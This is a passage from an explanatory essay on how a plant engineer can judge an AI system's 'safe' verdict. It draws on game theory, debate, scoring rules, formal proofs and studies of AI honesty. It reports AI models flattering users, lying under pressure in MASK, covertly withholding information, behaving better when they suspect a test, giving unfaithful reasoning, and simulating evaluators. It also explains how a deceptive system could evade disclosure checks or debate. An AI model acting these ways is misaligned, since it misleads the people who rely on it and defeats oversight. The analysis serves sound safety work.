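At this point, where the right share is 0.3, the system's target is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. If the right share is 0.2, its target is 0.3. Saying "high" would lead her to choose 0.65, so the system does better by saying "low", which leads her to choose 0.15. It has no reason to lie because two messages don't allow a small exaggeration, and a large one would overshoot its target. The two messages reduce her average squared error to 0.031, from 0.083 without any advice.

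With a bias of 0.1, no set of three or more messages would be stable. A bias of 0.02 would allow up to five messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would rule out any informative talk. So the closer the speaker's interests are to the hearer's, the more precise the speaker's credible statements can be. Informative talk isn't guaranteed even when it is possible. If the engineer ignored whatever the system said, it would have no reason to make its messages informative, and she would then be right to ignore them.

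This result implies that the engineer can't rely on the answer "safe" from a system that wants her to run every change, however dangerous, because they share no interest that could make the answer credible. But she might learn something by asking it to compare two changes. In *Clearly Biased Experts*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) proved that when a speaker's aims are common knowledge and there are at least two things to talk about, some informative talk is always possible, however strong the bias. One of their examples is a defence lawyer who admits that her client behaved badly in one respect in order to be believed about another. If the engineer will run at most one of the two changes, and the system has no preference about which, it gains nothing by recommending the more dangerous one. She would learn which change was safer, though both might be dangerous.

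Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof requires the hearer to know what the system wants, or at least to be nearly sure. But they also cite models in which knowing a speaker's bias doesn't help. Li and Madarász, for instance, found in 2008 that when a hearer is unsure which way a speaker is biased, revealing the direction makes communication worse, because the hearer then corrects for the bias and the speaker has a reason to exaggerate further.

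### Honest advisers who distort

The calculation for "unsafe" assumed that an honest system says what it finds. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that an honest adviser may have a good reason not to. Its example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her later advice on other subjects. She wants that advice to do some good, so she may recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is mistaken.

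In Morris's model, an adviser reports twice on whether the state of the world is 0 or 1. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants the decision maker to lean towards 1. Everybody learns the truth after each decision. In the second round the adviser has no further reason to protect a reputation, so if the advice is informative at all, the good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always says 1. The engineer's situation, as the formula describes it, matches this second round with "safe" in place of 1, except that Morris starts with the two states equally likely.

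In the first round, saying 1 harms the adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be correct. Suppose the system tells the engineer "safe". If the change proves safe, the chance that she is dealing with a deceiver rises slightly, from 10 to 10.5 per cent, because an honest system had a 95 per cent chance of giving that answer and a deceiver was certain to give it. If the change proves dangerous, the chance rises to 69 per cent. Had the system said "unsafe", she would have known it was honest, whatever happened next. Good advisers who care enough about their reputation will therefore say 0 too often. Morris proved that if they care very much, no informative advice is possible, because the decision maker knows they would say 0 regardless.

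Even a little of this behaviour makes "unsafe" much weaker evidence. Suppose an honest system that thinks a change is safe says "unsafe" one time in five, to avoid looking like a flatterer. The likelihood ratio of "unsafe" drops from 19 to 4. The ratio for "safe" also falls, from 6.6 to 5.8 when *q* is 0.1. The engineer might see the same pattern even if the system had no such plan, because a developer whose earlier product became notorious for flattery might train the next one to find fault.

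Concern for reputation also restrains bad advisers, and their early advice helps reveal who they are. Morris found that either benefit can outweigh the harm, depending on how much the first decision matters compared with the second.

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a version of this idea on 80 students in four sessions. Half played consultants and half played clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and which was worth nothing, and could send only a recommendation. The client could accept the recommendation or take an alternative worth a random amount up to $10, in which case the consultant earned nothing. In one version, consultants earned $8 for either project. In another, everyone knew that consultants earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In a third, each consultant was equally likely to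 have either pay scheme, and the client couldn't tell which. The results below come from the last five of ten rounds.

| Consultant's pay | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients who accepted "A" | Clients who accepted "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Known to be higher for A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden from the client | 56% if biased, 13% if unbiased | 19% if biased, 51% if unbiased | 52% | 72% |

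When clients knew about the bias, a recommendation of B was good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. When the bias was hidden, unbiased consultants recommended B in about half the cases where A was better, because they expected clients to distrust a recommendation of A. The likelihood ratio for a recommendation of B fell to about 2, no better than for a recommendation of A. Clients barely noticed and kept accepting recommendations of B too often. When they knew about the bias, they accepted too few recommendations of A, only 45 per cent, although accepting 68 per cent would have earned them the most.

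The experiment is small, and every group played the versions in the same order, so some of the extra lying may have come from practice. Unlike Morris's good adviser, the unbiased consultants also wanted a sale. Still, the clients' mistake suggests that when a speaker's motives are hidden, an answer that seems to go against the speaker's interest deserves less extra credit than it would if the engineer knew what that interest was.

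### A model of how people weigh motives

Few hearers calculate likelihood ratios, but psychologists have asked whether people's judgements follow a similar pattern. Sperber and colleagues call the mental abilities that protect people from misinformation "epistemic vigilance". *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) gives a mathematical model of vigilance about motives.

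Their model begins with a speaker who cares partly about the hearer and partly about himself. The speaker values an action by the hearer at

λ × (the hearer's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain),

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. Suppose one credit card would be worth 1 to the hearer and nothing to the speaker, and another would be worth nothing to the hearer and 1 to the speaker. A speaker with a λ of 0.3 values the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.7, so he will usually recommend the second. At a λ of 0.8 he will usually recommend the first.

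The speaker chooses his words by imagining a naive hearer who would act on them. A vigilant hearer asks which combinations of her gain, his gain and his benevolence would have led him to say what he did, and weighs each by how probable she thought it beforehand. If she learns that he gets a $1,000 bonus when she signs up for the card, the bonus explains his recommendation, and she has less reason to think the card is good. In the simulations, a hearer who was sure that the speaker was entirely selfish learned nothing from his recommendation.

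Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 77 people, who imagined a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommending a card in return for a bonus of $0 to $1,000. People trusted closer acquaintances more, and trusted everyone less as the bonus grew. When a stranger recommended the card, they went further than the simulated hearer and concluded that the card might be worse than others.

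*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports the larger experiments described earlier, which tested the same model with credit cards, houses and medicines. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers of 626 people at 0.94 or higher for each product, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did about as well. A second experiment, with 555 people, tested the two against each other by having adviser and listener share a reward, for example by splitting the bonus. A bigger bonus then increased trust, as the model predicted, whereas the simple rule predicted a decrease. The correlations were again about 0.96.

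These are averages, and the match was much looser for a typical individual. The researchers told participants exactly what each speaker stood to gain, and in the second experiment they excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the rewards were shared. People seem to do worse when deception is harder to recognise. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and showed limits in how they reasoned about clues that were random or deliberately misleading.

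The engineer can't confidently estimate the AI system's gain or its benevolence. The model lets her assign probabilities to many possible values instead, but the result would depend on the probabilities she chose, which is the problem of choosing *q* again.

### Whether language models discount motivated speakers

An honest and competent AI system can still mislead the engineer if it has believed a dishonest source. Before calling her change safe, the system might have read a web page where the valve's manufacturer exaggerates how much pressure the valve can take. The reliability of its answer then depends on how well it judges its sources.

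Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models three tests. The first came from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024), which found that competition encouraged people to give dishonest advice and made advice less influential. Two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. One player then either receives the other's advice or spies on the other's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, changed their estimates more after spying than after receiving advice. The other player also influenced them more when they were cooperating than when they were competing.

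In the second test, Wu and colleagues gave ten models the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines, and asked each model how much it trusted the speakers, how attractive it thought the incentives were, and how good it thought the product was. They then compared its product ratings with those the rational model would derive from its ratings of trust and incentives. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Models trained to reason at length before answering had lower correlations, from 0.72 for o3-mini down to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. For three small models, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.61.

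The third test used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for three large models never exceeded 0.19, and some were slightly negative. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The models also did better with short messages than with long ones, which suggests that the other material distracted them. So a model that can discount a salesman's claims in a simple story may fail to do so when it has to notice for itself that someone is selling something.

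Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks closer to the engineer's. In one task, a model had to choose which of four proposed code changes repaired a security flaw without introducing new ones. In the others, it had to avoid fraudulent listings in online shops or find a safe download among infected websites. Another model acted as an adviser. It knew the right answer, and the researchers told it either to help or to mislead.

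Without advice, the models solved between 67 and 74 per cent of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered their success by about 41 percentage points, and by 26 points on the code changes. Helpful advice raised it by 20 points. Models that did better without advice didn't reliably do better against a hostile adviser.

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked, but they tended not to use this ability to discount the adviser. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the adviser's recommendations from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Misleading recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

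A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average, but less than one point on the code changes. A second remedy, called a vigilance harness, recovered 36 points overall and more than 22 on the code changes. One query extracts the recommended action, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third gets the action the model would choose on its own. The harness then updates a score for the adviser's usefulness and follows the recommendation only if that score exceeds the model's own expected success rate.

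The protection can also make the model ignore good advice. Suppose the adviser's score starts at 0.5 and the model expects to succeed 70 per cent of the time alone. Under the harness's rules, a recommendation that the model rates at 0.8 raises the score only to 0.66, so the model ignores it. With helpful advisers, the harness lowered success by about 17 points.

The engineer could copy part of this method by writing down her own estimate of the risk before she asks the system, so that a persuasive answer can't influence it. But the harness works because the model can evaluate the recommended action itself. She can't judge whether running the program is a good idea, so her honest rating would be zero, which would leave the adviser's score unchanged.

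## Sources that must show evidence, face a rival or be paid for truth

The engineer can't judge the answer "safe", but she may be able to ask for something else. A car buyer who learns little by asking whether the brakes are good can ask to see the inspection report. The salesman can withhold the report, but if he can't forge it, the buyer may still be able to work out what is in it.

### Reading silence as bad news

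Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who earns more the more he sells. He can conceal any of his data about the product but can't misreport it, perhaps because customers can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that such a salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

Suppose an inspector has graded the brakes of every car on a lot from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (as new), and the five grades are equally common. A buyer knows that the salesman has the report, and she will pay more the better she thinks the brakes are. If she took his silence to mean average brakes, she would treat the car as a 3. He would then show her any 4 or 5, so silence would mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. That would give him a reason to show a 3 too. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so he would show a 2 as well. A 1 is the only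 grade he gains nothing by showing, so the buyer should take silence to mean a 1.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it applies to vague claims too. If the salesman says that the brakes are "at least a 3", the buyer should assume a 3, because a salesman whose brakes were a 4 would have said so. The process works even if the salesman isn't honest, as long as he is selfish in a way that the buyer understands.

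Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. If the salesman has ten results and she has time for three, he shows her the best three, and she should assume that none of the others is better than the worst of these. That assumption is a useful warning when the worst of the three is mediocre. But if an AI system shows the engineer three simulations in which the valves worked perfectly, the same assumption gives her no information about the other simulations, because none could have gone better.

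### What the hearer has to know

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker needs competing sources to learn the facts. They found that one interested source may be enough if she reasons well about strategy, understands which facts bear on her decision and knows what the source wants. If she lacks that skill or knowledge, even competing sources are not generally enough.

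The buyer in the example knew that the salesman had a report and wanted her to think well of the brakes. The engineer doesn't know what tests the system has run or what it wants her to believe, and either gap in her knowledge is enough to stop the unravelling.

Suppose that only half of the salesmen have a report and the buyer can't tell which. Out of 100 salesmen, 50 have no report, and their cars average 3. The other 50 have reports, ten for each grade. If those with 1s and 2s hide their reports, the buyer sees 70 cars without one, with an average grade of about 2.6. That is better than a 1 or a 2, so these salesmen gain by hiding their reports. It is worse than a 3, so everyone else with a report gains by showing it. The unravelling stops there. Even if only one salesman in ten lacked a report, those with 1s would still gain by staying silent.

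Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. The more evidence a hearer thinks a source has, the more sceptical she will be of anything short of full disclosure, so a source that wants to persuade her always prefers her to think it has little. Rappoport cites a study in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they noticed what the prosecutor hadn't shown them. An AI system that wanted approval would similarly benefit from seeming to have hardly tested the change.

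Suppose the buyer knows that a man on the lot has seen the report, but not what he wants. He may be a salesman, or another customer who wants the car and hopes that she will leave. If the two are equally likely and she treats silence as a 3, a salesman will hide 1s and 2s, and a rival customer will hide 4s and 5s. The hidden grades average 3, so his silence gives her no reason to change her estimate. She can't assume the worst when a source is silent if she doesn't know whether it would hide good news or bad. The engineer has this problem too, since the system might hide a failed test to win her approval, or a successful one because its developer trained it to be cautious.

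If the plant's simulator kept a record of every run, in a place the system couldn't edit, she would know how many tests there were and could demand any missing results. But the record would cover only the tests that the system chose to run. A system that wanted to keep her from learning about a fault could avoid the tests most likely to reveal it, and would then have no bad results to withhold.

### Weak arguments that backfire

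A hearer can also draw conclusions when a source offers less evidence than expected. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, who gives circumstantial evidence of guilt. A juror may come away thinking the defendant is more likely to be innocent, even though the evidence supports conviction, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

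Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied the effect with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one of them. The judge knows that one contestant wins if the decision is "longer" and the other wins if it is "shorter".

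Suppose stick lengths are whole inches, all equally likely, and the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If she picked it at random, the judge should raise the expected average from 5 inches to 5.2. But if she picked her longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the judge should lower the expected average to about 3.8.

The 723 participants first predicted which stick each contestant would choose from an example set, and then played the judge. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When this group saw a weak stick, such as 6 inches from the "longer" side, their beliefs moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other third, who had expected contestants to hold something back, averaged 50.1. The researchers measured these expectations and didn't create them, so some other difference between the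 groups, such as how hard they were thinking, may explain part of the gap.

Suppose the engineer asks for the best evidence that her change is safe, and the system replies that the code is neatly laid out. She should be more worried than before she asked, assuming the system wants her approval and would have found something better if it could. But Barnett and colleagues point out that a speaker with a hidden agenda may avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral. A moderate argument could therefore come from an honest system with moderate evidence or from a biased one that is holding back stronger arguments.

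If she asks for the strongest case on each side, a system that wants her approval could deliberately make a weak case for danger. She therefore needs that case to come from a source that wants to win.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can spare the hearer much of the work of inference when the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) explain the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, all the information is revealed if the evidence is verifiable and, whatever the truth is, at least one source wants the hearer to know it. A rival dealer will gladly show the buyer a bad report that the salesman has hidden. The buyer doesn't have to draw any conclusion from the salesman's silence, or even know which man is on which side. Rivals are therefore attractive to the engineer, who wouldn't need to know what each source wants if she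 could be sure that they wanted opposite things.

This result depends on verifiable evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari 2021) models two sources who know the truth, want opposite decisions, and can misreport at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The decision maker learns everything if lying is impossible and nothing if it is free, as in cheap talk, because each source would then recommend its own side whatever the truth was. When lying is possible but costly, each source sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. The decision maker gets conflicting reports, knows that at least one is false, and has to decide which source bears the burden of proof. If the two are evenly matched, she should follow the more extreme claim, since it would have cost a liar more to make.

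An AI system can probably produce a false argument as easily as a true one. If the engineer simply asks one system to argue for "safe" and another for "unsafe", she is close to the case where nothing deters lying. She can make lying harder by accepting only claims she can check, such as those that cite a line number or a simulation she can repeat.

Competition can even reduce what a hearer learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies that each sell a drug with a 20 per cent chance of working well for any patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its own drug would work for them. Each sells to 25 per cent of patients if neither does so, and to 34 per cent if both do. But if only one reveals the facts, it sells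 to 20 per cent and its rival to 40. So both keep quiet, although both would sell more if they agreed to reveal the facts. The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would want to publish its rival's failures.

The engineer should therefore let each source examine the other's claims as well as defend its own. She should also be careful about adding more sources. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, an additional source can leave a hearer worse off, because each source reveals less when others are likely to reveal more.

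### Witnesses and advocates

The easiest rival for the engineer to find is another copy of the same system. The copy adds little as a second witness because it had the same training, and in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model two signals that always agree count as one.

Different systems can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose the engineer is 70 per cent confident that her change is safe, and two systems each report evidence that is four times as likely if it is safe as if it isn't. If their evidence is independent, her confidence should rise to 97 per cent. If both systems read the same test log, it should rise only to 90 per cent. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell Me Why* that explanations are valuable because they let the hearer see which evidence she has already counted, which a bare verdict does not.

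Advocates can be useful without having independent information. Opposing lawyers often know the same facts, but each wants the jury to hear the ones the other leaves out. So two copies of a system could be useful as advocates even though they are poor witnesses, provided that each really aims to defeat the other. An instruction to argue for "unsafe" may not be enough to give a copy that aim. If training has given both copies the aim of pleasing the engineer, the one arguing for "unsafe" may let the other win.

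### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that developers create such opposition through training. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces her. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so systems would learn to win by telling the truth. The judge has to be able to follow the argument, even if she couldn't answer the question herself.

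Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Two language models that could read the text argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Language-model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The marked quotations were evidence that a debater could leave out but not forge, as in Milgrom's model. Lines of the control program could serve the engineer in a similar way, although a few lines may reveal less about a large program than a few sentences reveal about a story.

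A dishonest debater can exploit the size of such a program by dividing a false claim into hundreds of smaller ones. At least one of these must be false, but nobody may be able to find it in a reasonable time. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025, in which one debater divides the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion about the whole. A control program may not meet this condition, since one wrong line can open a valve.

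### Paying for true answers

The engineer could also pay a source for being right rather than for winning, an approach forecasters have used for decades. Suppose a consultant thinks that a change is 80 per cent likely to be safe. He states a probability, and the engineer later fines him the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. If he says 0.8, he expects to lose 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If he exaggerates and says 1, he expects to lose 0.2, and if he hedges and says 0.5, he will lose 0.25. His expected fine is lowest when he states the probability he believes. A payment rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

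Srinivasan and colleagues extend the approach to reasons. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, and each earns a payment based on how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast. Since writing out reasons takes effort, the supervisor must commit in advance to ignoring any report without them. Each expert then has an incentive to report their beliefs and reasons honestly if the others do. They suggest that developers might use a similar scheme to train AI systems.

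Payments like these work only if someone eventually learns the truth and the source wants the payment. If the engineer makes the change and no valve jams for ten years, she can settle with the consultant. But a fault that appears only in rare conditions may stay hidden longer, and an AI system answering her question today may gain nothing from a payment in ten years. Developers instead reward the system during training and hope it stays truthful after the rewards stop.

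### What rewards in training cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether that hope can ever be a certainty. They take the problem from Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, who wrote in 2021 about how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including latent facts, which its developers can't observe. The developers can't directly reward true answers about such facts because they don't know which answers are true.

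The paper models the situation as a causal diagram in which some variables are the system's decisions and one is its reward. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. This seems to mean that developers could reward true answers where they can check them and expect honesty everywhere else.

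One of their examples shows why this may fail. Developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer, all of which are right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies give the same answers throughout training and earn the same rewards. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest system would report that this code is faulty, while a system that simulates the engineer would report that it is fine.

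Two theorems follow from this ambiguity. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system will end up simulating the evaluator, because that earns the most reward. Random mistakes may do no harm, since the system can't predict them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or a simulator, and developers can't be certain which they have.

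The second theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training. This holds for a method that uses only the system's answers, but may not hold for one that also uses signs inside the system of what it believes. The paper also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The first theorem also assumes that the system's answers affect nothing in the world except its reward, which is false when an answer leads someone to run a program on a plant.

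The second theorem proves only that a simulator is possible, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. It doesn't show how probable a simulator is, and an honest system may be much more likely. Still, the engineer now has a better reason not to set the chance of a misleading "safe" at zero. Even without any wish to deceive her, a simulator would call her program safe whenever an engineer like her would have thought it was.

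Evidence and debate can help with this problem by improving the evaluator, which leaves fewer questions on which a simulator and an honest system differ. For some questions, the evaluator can be a program that doesn't make mistakes.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that both involve choosing one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiplying the chosen numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible choice, while the determinant gives some of those products a minus sign before adding them. The determinant is quick to calculate. The theorem implies that the permanent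 has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually outgrows any fixed power of the table's size.

Anthropic published its proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published a different one less than four hours later. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's internal Claude model wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files.

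Anthropic and OpenAI are interested sources, and nobody can say for certain what their models aim at, but neither fact matters to a proof checked in Lean. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from earlier ones, so a deceptive model would have to write the same kind of proof as an honest one. Burge held that a mathematician could trust a computer as she would a colleague, but with a proof in Lean she doesn't have to trust the prover, only the much simpler program that checks its work.

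She does have to read the theorem. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article on the two proofs, points out that Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one the paper describes. Someone could have left out a condition or changed a definition, and only a person who knows what the theorem should mean can catch this. She can't rely on an announcement instead. When OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published claim was narrower than the company's earlier announcement suggested.

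The engineer wants to know whether her change is safe, and Lean has no definition of "safe". But a program follows exact rules, so she could ask the system to prove specific properties of it, such as that valves 3 and 7 never open together, that the program never commands a pressure above 40 bar, or that it responds to every alarm within 50 milliseconds. For each property it proved, it would no longer matter that the program is too large for her to check by hand, or that the system might prefer her to hear "safe".

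She would have to read the formal statements as carefully as a mathematician reads a theorem. If the system wrote them, it could have defined "open" as "fully open", and the proof would then allow valve 3 to be 99 per cent open at the same time as valve 7. It could also have assumed that the pressure sensors always work. A system that wanted her approval could mislead her this way with a flawless proof. But a page of definitions is much easier to check than the program, and she could ask a rival system to look for a dangerous situation that the definitions permit.

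If the system failed to produce a proof, she would have to work out why. The property might be false, or true but hard to prove, or the system might not have tried very hard. She can also ask it to look for a counterexample, a sequence of sensor readings that makes the program open both valves. She could check one in the simulator within minutes, whatever the system's reason for giving it to her.

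A proof can answer only part of the engineer's question. Someone has to decide which properties make a plant safe, and accidents often involve one that nobody thought to list. A proof about the program also doesn't cover rust, faulty wiring or how a valve behaves in cold weather. It has to rely on assumptions about the equipment, for example that valve 7 closes within two seconds of receiving the command. The engineer can test that assumption herself with a stopwatch, so she doesn't need to take an AI system's word for it.

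## What is known about the motives and honesty of current AI systems

A proof can settle whether valves 3 and 7 ever open together, but the engineer has other questions that nobody can express in Lean. To judge the system's answers to those, she needs some idea of what it aims at. By the end of 2026 there is a fair amount of evidence about these aims, some from the developers' own tests and some from outsiders who have worked inside the companies. The evidence doesn't point to a single motive, because an AI system's answers can be biased for at least three different reasons.

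### Three reasons an answer can lean

Training may reward answers that please people. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it.

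DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human ratings builds in this kind of failure. Raters prefer a confident, complete answer to one that admits uncertainty, so models learn to sound confident. In one example, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute, then admitted when challenged that it had no way of knowing the time. DeVilling uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on this training, since raters do mark down errors they notice. But an indifferent system that would tell the engineer "safe" whatever the state of the valves still counts towards *q*, the probability that she is dealing with a deceiver, even if it has nothing to hide.

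A developer's own interests are another source of bias. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its hidden instructions included a line to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed the line, and one of its co-founders said an employee had added it without asking. This bias was easy to find because someone had written it in plain English and Grok would repeat it to users. The same preference would be much harder to spot if it came from the choice of training data. The engineer probably doesn't need to worry about this kind of bias when she asks about valves, unless the developer also sells control programs.

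A system may also acquire goals that nobody chose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has worked with OpenAI to study how OpenAI's models change during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores the model's attempts. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that as training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for, and even over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. A system with this goal would answer the engineer as if a grader were scoring its answer, and she doesn't know what that grader prefers.

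Any of the three motives could produce a false "safe", but she can test for the first, the wish to please her. She could submit the change once as her own work and once as that of a contractor she would be glad to prove wrong. If the verdict depends on what she seems to hope for, the system is trying to please her. A developer's interest would bias the answers on certain subjects no matter who asked. An acquired goal is the hardest to test for, because she would have to guess the goal before she knew what pattern to look for.

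### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false answer doesn't show that a system has lied. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects. A system deceives when it leads someone to a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. Hallucinations don't count, because they come from a lack of ability and gain the system nothing. The definition doesn't refer to the system's intentions, but it does refer to its beliefs, so anyone measuring deception must first find out what the system believes.

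In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues designed a test called MASK to measure a model's honesty apart from its accuracy. They ask a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something else, for example by casting it as the press officer of a company with something to hide, and ask about the same fact. If it contradicts its earlier answer, they count a lie. If its neutral answers were inconsistent, it had no settled belief to lie about. They score accuracy by whether the belief is true. Across 30 models, the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest.

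Other tests rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In conversations typical of ChatGPT's users, OpenAI searched this reasoning for signs that the answer misrepresented what the model had thought or done. It also removed the pictures from questions about charts and counted how often a model still answered confidently. OpenAI and Apollo Research together looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. They compared models before and after training them to reason about rules against such behaviour.

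| Test (all 2025) | What counted as dishonest | How often |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, 30 models | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Roughly 20 to 60% |
| MASK, as xAI reported it | The same | Grok 4: 43%; Grok 4.1: 49% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | Reasoning that showed the answer was misleading | o3: 4.8%; GPT-5: 2.1% |
| Questions with the picture missing | Answering as if the picture were there | o3: 86.7%; GPT-5: 9% |
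| Covert actions | Withholding or distorting relevant information | o3: 13%, then 0.4% after training; o4-mini: 8.7%, then 0.3% |

MASK is the best of these tests at separating lies from mistakes, but the rates of lying it reports are high partly because the roles it assigns encourage lying. A model that plays a press officer and defends the company is doing what someone asked it to do, which isn't quite the same as misleading the person it works for. The results of the tests with missing images are ambiguous for a different reason, because a model that describes an absent chart may have failed to detect that it was missing.

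Searching a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and often it doesn't. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint frequently changed the answer, but the models' reasoning acknowledged it only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

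The fall in covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent is large, but the researchers also found that the models' reasoning mentioned more often after the training that the situation might be a test. Models behaved better when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when nobody is testing, and the engineer's thousand checked answers have the same weakness.

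These models are now old, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, writes that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As the title suggests, cheating on unimportant tasks matters because a model that does it may also cheat when more depends on the result. It is less safe to infer that a model that doesn't cheat on unimportant tasks won't cheat on important ones. The model may have stopped cheating because it has become more honest, or because developers have become better at catching the kinds of cheating they test for.

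### The comparison with talking apes

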